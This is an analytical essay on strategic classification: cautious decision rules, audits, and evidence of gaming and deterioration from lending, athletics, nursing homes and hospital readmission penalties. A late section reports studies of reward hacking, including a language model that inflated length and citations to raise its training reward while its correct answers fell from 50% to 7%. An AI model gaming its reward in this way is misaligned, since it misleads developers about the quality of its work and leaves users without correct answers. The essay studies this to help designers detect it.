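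In the comparisons that tracked individual movements, almost all the qualified people the cautious networks rejected stayed qualified after moving. Caution worked less well where training had not removed the false positives before people moved. On OULAD, the false positive rate rose as people became able to move farther. Raising the acceptance threshold to 0.9 helped less than penalizing false positives during training, perhaps because raising the threshold doesn't change how the network ranks people.

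These results depend heavily on the tree. It fits the original data almost perfectly, but people move to points that may not be in those data. On OULAD, it predicted the labels of left-out students correctly only about 60% of the time, so its label for a student's new features is not much better than a guess. Attias and colleagues repeated the tests with four other models as the true rule, and with a rule that counted people as qualified only if all five models classified them that way. The pattern was similar each time, but all five models were fit to the same data.

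The movements were not very realistic either. The features people could change included a census sampling weight in Adult and the deprivation level of the student's area in OULAD. The experiments support the claim that caution helps when the observed features determine the label, but they don't show that real applicants would improve.

### The costs of caution

The improvement loss doesn't count two drawbacks of a cautious rule. Qualified people may have to make an effort just to get accepted, and some unqualified people who could have become qualified have no accepted point within reach. The table shows both for the evenly spread score with r = 0.05, with all figures given as shares of the population.

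| Published cut-off above the true one | Improvement error | Qualified people who have to move | People who become qualified | People who could have become qualified but don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.07 | 2% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

The first three cut-offs do equally well on the improvement loss, although the third requires all the effort to come from qualified people and helps nobody else. It is a shift like the employer's earlier one from 50 to 60. Naggita calls this kind of shift reasonable but points out that it gives up everyone who might become qualified under another rule.

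Attias and colleagues define a second loss for the last column. It is the probability that

f*(x) = 0 and 1[Δ_{f*}(x) = {x}] ≠ 1[Δ_h(x) = {x}].

Δ_h(x) = {x} means that the person stays put under the rule h. For a cautious rule, the second loss therefore counts unqualified people who would move and become qualified if the designer published the true rule, but who have nowhere to go under h. (The paper prints "=" between the two brackets, but its explanation requires "≠".)

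In the graph model, a learner can bring both losses to zero, but it may need many more examples. The classifier must accept at least one qualified neighbour of every unqualified profile that has any. If some of these profiles have only one qualified neighbour, the earlier case with 1,000 profiles needs about 9,900 examples instead of 194.

Neither loss includes the effort of people who were already qualified. *Online Learning with Improving Agents* lists the trade-off between this effort and accuracy as an open problem. A designer can still estimate the effort by counting the qualified people in past data whom the rule would reject.

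More data reduces both drawbacks of caution. With a single evenly spread score and m examples, the closure algorithm's cut-off is on average about 1/(m + 1) above the true one, which is 0.017 with 59 examples and 0.0017 with 599. A designer who can collect more examples should therefore do so even after the improvement error has reached zero.

Caution also harms some people more than others if some find it harder to move. Suppose the published cut-off is 0.03 above the true one. The rule makes no errors on people who can move 0.05, but among those who can move only 0.02, it permanently rejects qualified people who start less than 0.01 above the true cut-off. The designer should therefore choose the level of caution with the least mobile group in mind.

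### When a hidden feature falls

The closure algorithm's guarantee assumes that anyone who reaches an accepted point has that point's label. This assumption can fail if the label depends on something the designer doesn't measure, even when the examples fit a simple rule perfectly.

The athletes in the earlier example need an endurance of 60, but the selectors judge them on sprint power alone. Suppose each athlete's endurance equals her sprint power plus 10 before anyone responds. A sprint cut-off of 50 then classifies everybody correctly, and selectors using the closure algorithm will publish a cut-off at or slightly above 50. If athletes can raise their power by up to 5, then under the theory any cut-off from 50 to 55 has zero error.

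Now suppose, as in the earlier example, that each unit of power gained through training lowers endurance by half a unit. An athlete with power 50.5 and endurance 60.5 is qualified. If the cut-off is 52, she gains 1.5 units of power and is accepted, but her endurance drops to 59.75, so she is no longer qualified. The table assumes 30 athletes for each unit of sprint power.

| Cut-off | Athletes accepted after training although unqualified | How many of them were qualified before training |
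|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 0 |
| 52 | 110 | 20 |
| 55 | 50 | 50 |

A higher cut-off reduces wrongful acceptances because fewer unqualified athletes can reach it. But over this range, it also causes more qualified athletes to lose their qualification, because more of them have to train, and train harder. At a cut-off of 55, every wrongly accepted athlete was qualified before training. So caution prevents deterioration when the danger is accepting a point that was already unqualified, but it can cause deterioration when the danger is the training itself.

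As with the lender, more examples from before the athletes respond to the classifier won't reveal the problem. The selectors could measure endurance and require a minimum for it too. If they can't measure it for every applicant, they could test some athletes after training.

Naggita gives a learning method that uses such tests. The designer starts with a list of possible criteria and accepts anyone who meets at least one. The designer then observes which criterion each person in a batch chooses to meet and checks whether that person is truly qualified afterwards. If someone isn't, the designer deletes the criterion that person chose and tries a new batch. The process stops when everyone in a batch is truly qualified or no criteria are left.

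With K criteria, each batch needs (1/ε)·ln(K/δ) people. For ten criteria and ε = δ = 5%, that is 106 people per batch and at most 1,060 in total. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final list wrongly accepts at most a share ε of the population. The share it correctly accepts is within ε of the highest share any list could correctly accept without wrongly accepting anyone.

This guarantee holds even if the observed features don't determine the label, because it relies on what happened to people who actually responded. However, each batch needs new people from the same population, and the method can detect a bad criterion only after people have responded to it. In the athlete example, the method could delete every sprint cut-off from 50 to 55, but by then some athletes would have lost the endurance that qualified them.

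## Checking a deployed classifier against the outcome it is meant to track

Naggita's method finds bad criteria by testing people after they respond. A designer can do the same with a rule already in use. Any harm this reveals has already happened, so the designer should start checking on the day the rule takes effect and, where possible, test people beforehand.

### Four checks, in order

The designer first needs a measure of the true label that people aren't rewarded for doing well on. The athlete's selectors, for example, could give a random sample of athletes an endurance test and ignore the results when selecting. If the results counted, athletes would train for that test, and it would become less useful as a check. The sample should include rejected people, because some of them stop being qualified and still don't get accepted, like the athlete who trained to a sprint power of 49 when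 the cut-off was 50. A lender can't see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so it has to approve a small random share of the people its rule rejects.

The next check is to compare people exposed to the rule with similar people who aren't. Miller and colleagues measure improvement as the effect of exposure on the true label, so the designer could estimate it directly by publishing the rule only in randomly chosen regions. If the designer can't randomize, they can launch the rule in stages and use people in the later stages as a comparison group until the rule reaches them.

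Next, the designer should follow people whom the rule first rejects and later accepts. This group includes anyone who becomes unqualified but is accepted anyway. Some of these people will have passed the second time by luck, so the designer should also retest people in the unexposed group who failed at first.

The last check is to look separately at people who changed their features in response to the classifier, because an average over everybody hides what happens to a small group. But people who choose to change may differ from those who don't, for instance in ambition. It is safer to group people by their starting features, which the classifier can't have influenced, and to compare people who were exposed to the classifier with people who weren't, among those who started just below the cut-off.

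| Rewarded feature, compared with unexposed people | True label, compared with unexposed people | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | The same | Gaming |
| Higher | Higher | Improvement |
| Higher | Lower | Deterioration |
| The same | The same overall, but low among those accepted | Poor selection, with nobody changed |

### A decline that old labels hide

Suppose the selectors test 1,000 athletes before publishing a sprint cut-off and again afterwards. The counts are invented.

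| Athletes | Number | Qualified before | Qualified after | Wrong decisions by old labels | Wrong decisions by new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changing | 300 | 290 | 290 | 10 | 10 |
| Accepted after training | 200 | 180 | 120 | 20 | 80 |
| Rejected, didn't change | 500 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 440 | 60 | 120 |

Before anyone trained, the rule would have rejected the 180 qualified athletes in the second row, and its accuracy would have been 78%. Its accuracy is now 94% on the old labels and 88% on the new ones, but 60 fewer athletes are qualified. Even with the right labels, accuracy can improve while the population gets worse, so the selectors need to count qualified people as well as errors.

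*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) defines performative risk as a rule's expected error on the data its own deployment produces, which here is 12%. A rule is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to those data, so that retraining wouldn't change it. A stable rule can still do harm. For example, the lender's harmful rule for credit accounts becomes stable once the lender has refitted the constant term.

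The net loss of 60 could consist of 70 athletes who lost their qualification and 10 who gained one. It could also have causes other than the rule. If 1,000 athletes not exposed to the rule went from 500 qualified to 480 over the same months, with 25 losing their qualification and 5 gaining one, the rule accounts for a loss of 40, or 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point. If the selectors had tested both groups only afterwards, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and they could easily mistake the loss for chance.

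### Phone use in Kenya

In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) tested in the field whether a designer can allow for people's responses in advance. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to run an app that recorded their phone use. The setting mimics digital lending, where lenders base credit decisions on phone data. Each week the app offered each person a randomly assigned payment rule. In some weeks the payment was fixed, and in others it depended on a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call.

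These weeks showed how easily people could change each behaviour. A reward of one US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while the same reward for each person called during working hours raised the number called by only about 0.5. The researchers then fitted two rules that predicted income from phone use. They fitted the standard rule to the original data and the other to the features people would have after a best response, using the earlier formula, x + C⁻¹w. In the final weeks, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they were high earners. The table gives the typical error in these payments (the root mean squared error), in dollars.

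| Situation | Standard rule | Rule that anticipates responses |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 3.574 | 3.583 |
| Incentive, rule kept secret | 3.549 | 3.525 |
| Incentive, rule disclosed | 3.675 | 3.484 |

The standard rule looks slightly better on data without incentives, but once people could see the rule, the other rule had an error about 5% lower. The figures for disclosed rules come from only 90 and 74 weekly observations, and phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income to begin with. When Björkegren and colleagues pooled all the traits they tested, disclosure reduced performance by 17% for the standard rules and 6% for the others.

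The experiment shows gaming, with no gain in the true outcome. Making more calls doesn't raise anybody's income, and the researchers judged each payment against a trait they treated as fixed, so the experiment could not have shown the true outcome getting worse. They saw signs that rewarding one behaviour changes others. For example, paying people for missed incoming calls also led them to send more texts. But most such estimates were noisy, so the researchers set all the interaction costs to zero, although a designer worried about worsening the true outcome would need those estimates.

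171 people, including researchers and online workers, predicted how Kenyans would respond. The costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs, so asking people who know the field may be a cheap way to get a first estimate.

A simulation also tested the common practice of retraining a rule after people respond. The original rule had a squared error of 0.27 on its training data and about 3,961 once people responded. Retraining made the rule swing between high and low weights on the easiest feature to change. Each new version fitted the previous round's data far better than it predicted what people did next.

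### Nursing homes and attendance awards

Two studies of American nursing homes come closer to detecting deterioration. In April 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, began publishing quality scores for nursing homes in six states, and it extended the scheme nationwide that November. The published scores covered only some aspects of quality. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that scores improved on the reported aspects and deteriorated on the unreported ones.

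Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, describes the design in detail. Inspectors check each home about once a year on roughly 190 items and issue a citation for each item below the minimum standard. Most of these items were not in the published scores, so citations largely measured quality that the new reward did not cover. Homes in the other states were the unexposed group. Inspections were timed more or less at random, so inspectors saw some homes before April and others after. The sample contained 5,434 homes.

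The published share of residents with bladder or bowel problems fell by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.6%. Of the other four published scores that Lu examined, only one improved significantly. Citations rose by 1.2 per inspection relative to the other states, with the increase in the categories of residents' quality of life and administration. Unreported items in medical care hardly changed, perhaps because work on the published scores also improves some of these items but takes nurses' time away from others. Nonprofit and for-profit homes responded in the same way. The average health of residents didn't change significantly, so homes were probably not just admitting healthier people.

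These results show that parts of the true outcome fell, but not necessarily the whole. Lu warns that nobody knows how much each aspect of quality is worth, and that if the published ones matter most, shifting effort towards them may help residents. The 2012 paper found no evidence that homes cut the resources they put into quality, which also suggests that they moved effort from some aspects to others.

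Published scores can also mislead because the homes report many of them themselves. KFF's *Key Issues in Long-Term Services and Supports Quality* notes evidence that homes inflate these scores. It reports that several of the scores improved between 2011 and 2016, but about 93% of homes received at least one citation in 2015, roughly the same share as ten years earlier. In 2016 the agency added measures based on insurance claims, which should be more accurate. However, the University of Minnesota School of Public Health describes a study that found many homes were genuinely trying to provide better care when they raised their scores.

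Miller and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Gubler and co-authors of workplace attendance awards as evidence against the plausible idea that rewarding punctuality makes workers more productive. As they describe it, the study found no gain in productivity, which is a weaker result than a fall.

### Penalties for hospital readmissions

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program is the most serious possible case of deterioration, and the most disputed. The US government announced the program in 2010 and has used it since October 2012 to fine hospitals if too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. It initially covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A hospital can reduce readmissions by caring for patients better or by turning away people who need to come back, so deaths are the natural outcome to check.

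*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality* followed 115,245 heart-failure patients at 416 hospitals. From the years before the program to its penalty phase, the risk-adjusted 30-day readmission rate fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, while the risk-adjusted death rate rose from 7.2% to 8.6% within 30 days and from 31.3% to 36.3% within a year. A review, *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*, lists another study, of 124,287 patient records, that also found higher heart-failure mortality in the penalty phase.

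Mortality might have been rising anyway. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) allowed for this in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* by dividing ten years of data, including 3.2 million heart-failure hospitalizations, into four equal periods, two before the announcement and two after. The death rate within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods, by 0.49 after the announcement and by another 0.52 after the penalties began. The later increases exceeded the earlier one by 0.22 and 0.25 points. Most of the overall increase was among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning people away.

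However, Wadhera and colleagues found no significant link between the penalties and deaths within 45 days of admission. Deaths after discharge can rise partly because fewer patients die in the hospital, and counting from admission avoids this problem. They concluded that it was still unclear whether the program had caused the increase in deaths after discharge.

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, dispute the link. They checked whether monthly trends changed when the program was announced and when penalties began. For heart failure, deaths after discharge were already rising by 0.004 percentage points a month before the announcement. They rose by 0.010 points a month after it and by 0.006 under the penalties, but neither change in the trend was statistically significant. Readmissions, however,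 started falling sharply at the announcement.

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. Khera and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the first change in trend runs from −0.002 to 0.015 points a month. A change of about 0.015, just inside the interval, would produce the 0.22-point excess that Wadhera and colleagues found. Khera and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with no harm, but it doesn't rule out harm of that size.

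Selection could also explain part of the rise. Khera and colleagues report that heart-failure admissions fell over these years and that the patients admitted were sicker on average. If hospitals admit fewer mild cases, mortality among admitted patients rises even if nobody gets worse care. Both teams adjusted for the patient characteristics they could measure, but this may not fully account for how much sicker the patients were.

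Other evidence also weakens the case against the program. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* found that heart-failure readmissions fell twice as much among Black patients as among white patients at the same hospitals, but mortality rose only among the white patients. If avoiding readmissions caused deaths, we would expect mortality to rise more among the Black patients. *ACA hospital readmission program did not increase patients' mortality risk*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study of claims from 2008 to 2016 that found no evidence of increased mortality linked to the program. That study isn't fully independent of the one by Khera and colleagues, because its senior author, Harlan Krumholz, worked on both.

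Heart-failure mortality after discharge rose, but nobody has established that the penalties caused it. The main studies on both sides compare later years with earlier ones, so their conclusions depend on what they assume would have happened without the program. A staged launch, like the one for nursing-home scores, would have let them compare hospitals already in the program with hospitals that had not yet joined.

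### When the responding agent is a model in training

Developers often train a language model by having a program score its answers and then making high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The scoring program corresponds to the classifier, and the model in training to the person who responds to it. The developer can easily make the comparison with an unexposed group by keeping a copy of the original model.

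In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended only on an answer's length and its number of citations and legal terms. They also recorded a correctness score that did not affect training: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. During training, the reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 while the correctness score stayed flat near zero.

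That looks like pure gaming, but a test on 320 new questions showed a collapse.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Answers in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The correctness score didn't reveal this because a model that doesn't answer scores close to zero, as does one that is right about half the time. Before training, the model got 160 questions right and 128 wrong, an average score of +0.10 per question. Afterwards it got 23 right and 12 wrong, an average of +0.03. A designer who keeps an unrewarded measure should therefore check that it can detect the kinds of failure the rule might cause.

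The model mostly stopped giving answers because the reward favoured longer responses. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (word fragments) and the required answer came at the end, so it was cut off as responses grew to fill the limit. Sahoo and Shenk note that the model might also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, and that a test with a higher limit would help distinguish the two explanations.

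If the true label is whether the user gets a correct answer, the model's performance clearly deteriorated. It is uncertain whether the model became worse at legal reasoning. It was right more often when it did answer, but this result is based on only about 35 questions. On a smaller test set, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 54% to one out of five.

### Reward hacking as a problem of divided effort

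Reward hacking is the term for a model getting high scores without doing what its developers want. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, explain it with Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. The quality of a model's work has N dimensions, the evaluation measures only K of them, and the model divides a limited amount of effort among all N. Each dimension i has a value wᵢ to the developer, and each measured one has a reward rᵢ. The model behaves as if the weight on each dimension were

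λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation measures it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the developer's real goal, drives the model's behaviour. Unmeasured dimensions always get the lowest weight relative to their true value. Wang and Huang prove that the model puts less effort into them than the developer would want, so total quality falls short of the best possible. Dividing a dimension's weight by wᵢ gives a distortion index, which developers can estimate before deployment because they can inspect the scoring program.

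Suppose accuracy and clarity each have value 1, only clarity is measured, its reward is 1 and λ is 0.5. The weights are then 1 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy. If quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort put into it, a model with 100 units of effort spends 80 on clarity and 20 on accuracy. Total quality is 13.4, compared with 14.1 for an equal split.

This proves that there is a shortfall, but it doesn't prove a decline. If the model previously put 10 units into each dimension, both have improved, but if it put 50 into each, accuracy has fallen. Only a comparison with the original model can show which happened. The proof also assumes that the best division of effort gives some to every dimension. If it gives none to an unmeasured dimension, the evaluation may not distort anything.

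Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as models use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that also needs evaluation. With one dimension for each tool and each pair, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. If an evaluation covers five dimensions per tool, its coverage falls from 91% to 10%. But this calculation weights all dimensions equally, and many interactions may hardly matter.

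The analogy with an employee has other limits. Wang and Huang require only that the model behave as if it were maximizing a weighted sum, and developers would have to test whether each system does this. In their formal model, effort on one dimension can harm another only by using up the budget. That fits the legal model, where longer text left no room for the answer, but it leaves out actions with harmful side effects, such as the athlete's sprint training. Training also changes the model itself, so the new behaviour remains when the scoring stops, whereas an employee can return to old habits when a bonus ends.

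### How audits change the response

Checks of this kind tell a designer what people did. Audits with consequences can also change what they do. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the designer choose a linear classifier together with an audit policy, which sets the probability p of detecting a fake for each feature that people can fake. The stakes, Δ, are the difference between being accepted and being caught, including any penalty. If costs rise in proportion to the size of the change, faking a feature has a total price of

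cost of faking + pΔ.

People fake it only if this price is lower than both the cost of the cheapest honest route and the value of acceptance.

In the paper's example, acceptance is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so Δ is 2. The table lists the cost of each way of getting accepted.

| Way to get accepted | 5% detection | 40% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Really raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 |
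| Fake income | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Misreport assets | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant misreports assets when the detection rate is 5% but earns the credential when it is 40%. Detecting 20% of false asset reports and 15% of false income claims would be just enough to deter both. If no honest way to gain acceptance were worthwhile, deterred applicants would stay rejected.

Only the product pΔ affects behaviour, so rare detection with a severe penalty can deter faking as effectively as frequent detection with a mild one. But severe penalties are worse for honest people, because audits are sometimes wrong and each false accusation then does more harm. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who cares about everyone prefers mild penalties and more detection. In their analysis, the best level of auditing is the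 lowest that deters faking.

These audits check whether a feature is real, not whether acquiring it improved the outcome. Suppose the lender rewards credit accounts, and it costs a borrower 0.2 to forge an account and 0.6 to open one. With the same stakes, if audits catch 5% of forgeries, borrowers forge accounts and their ability to repay stays the same. If audits catch 40%, borrowers open real accounts instead, which lowers their expected repayment.

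Auditing the true label itself avoids this. The athlete who needed 6 more units of sprint power could get them at a cost of 18 by letting her endurance fall to 59, or at a cost of 18.5 by keeping it at 60, which is enough to stay qualified. If acceptance is worth 20 to her and she would lose it by failing an endurance test, a 2.5% chance of being tested is enough to make her stop at 60. In practice, the chance would have to be somewhat higher, since she can't control her endurance that precisely.

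People may also improve only while they are being checked. Chen and Dillender (2025) found in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* that nursing homes respond strongly to a central quality inspection, but that nearly all the responses disappear as soon as it ends. The ratings still help predict which homes are better than others, but not how good their care normally is. If athletes knew the date of an endurance test, they could likewise recover their endurance for that day and neglect it afterwards, so the selectors should test on random dates. They should also keep a separate sample whose results don't count, because athletes will prepare for any test that can lose them their place.
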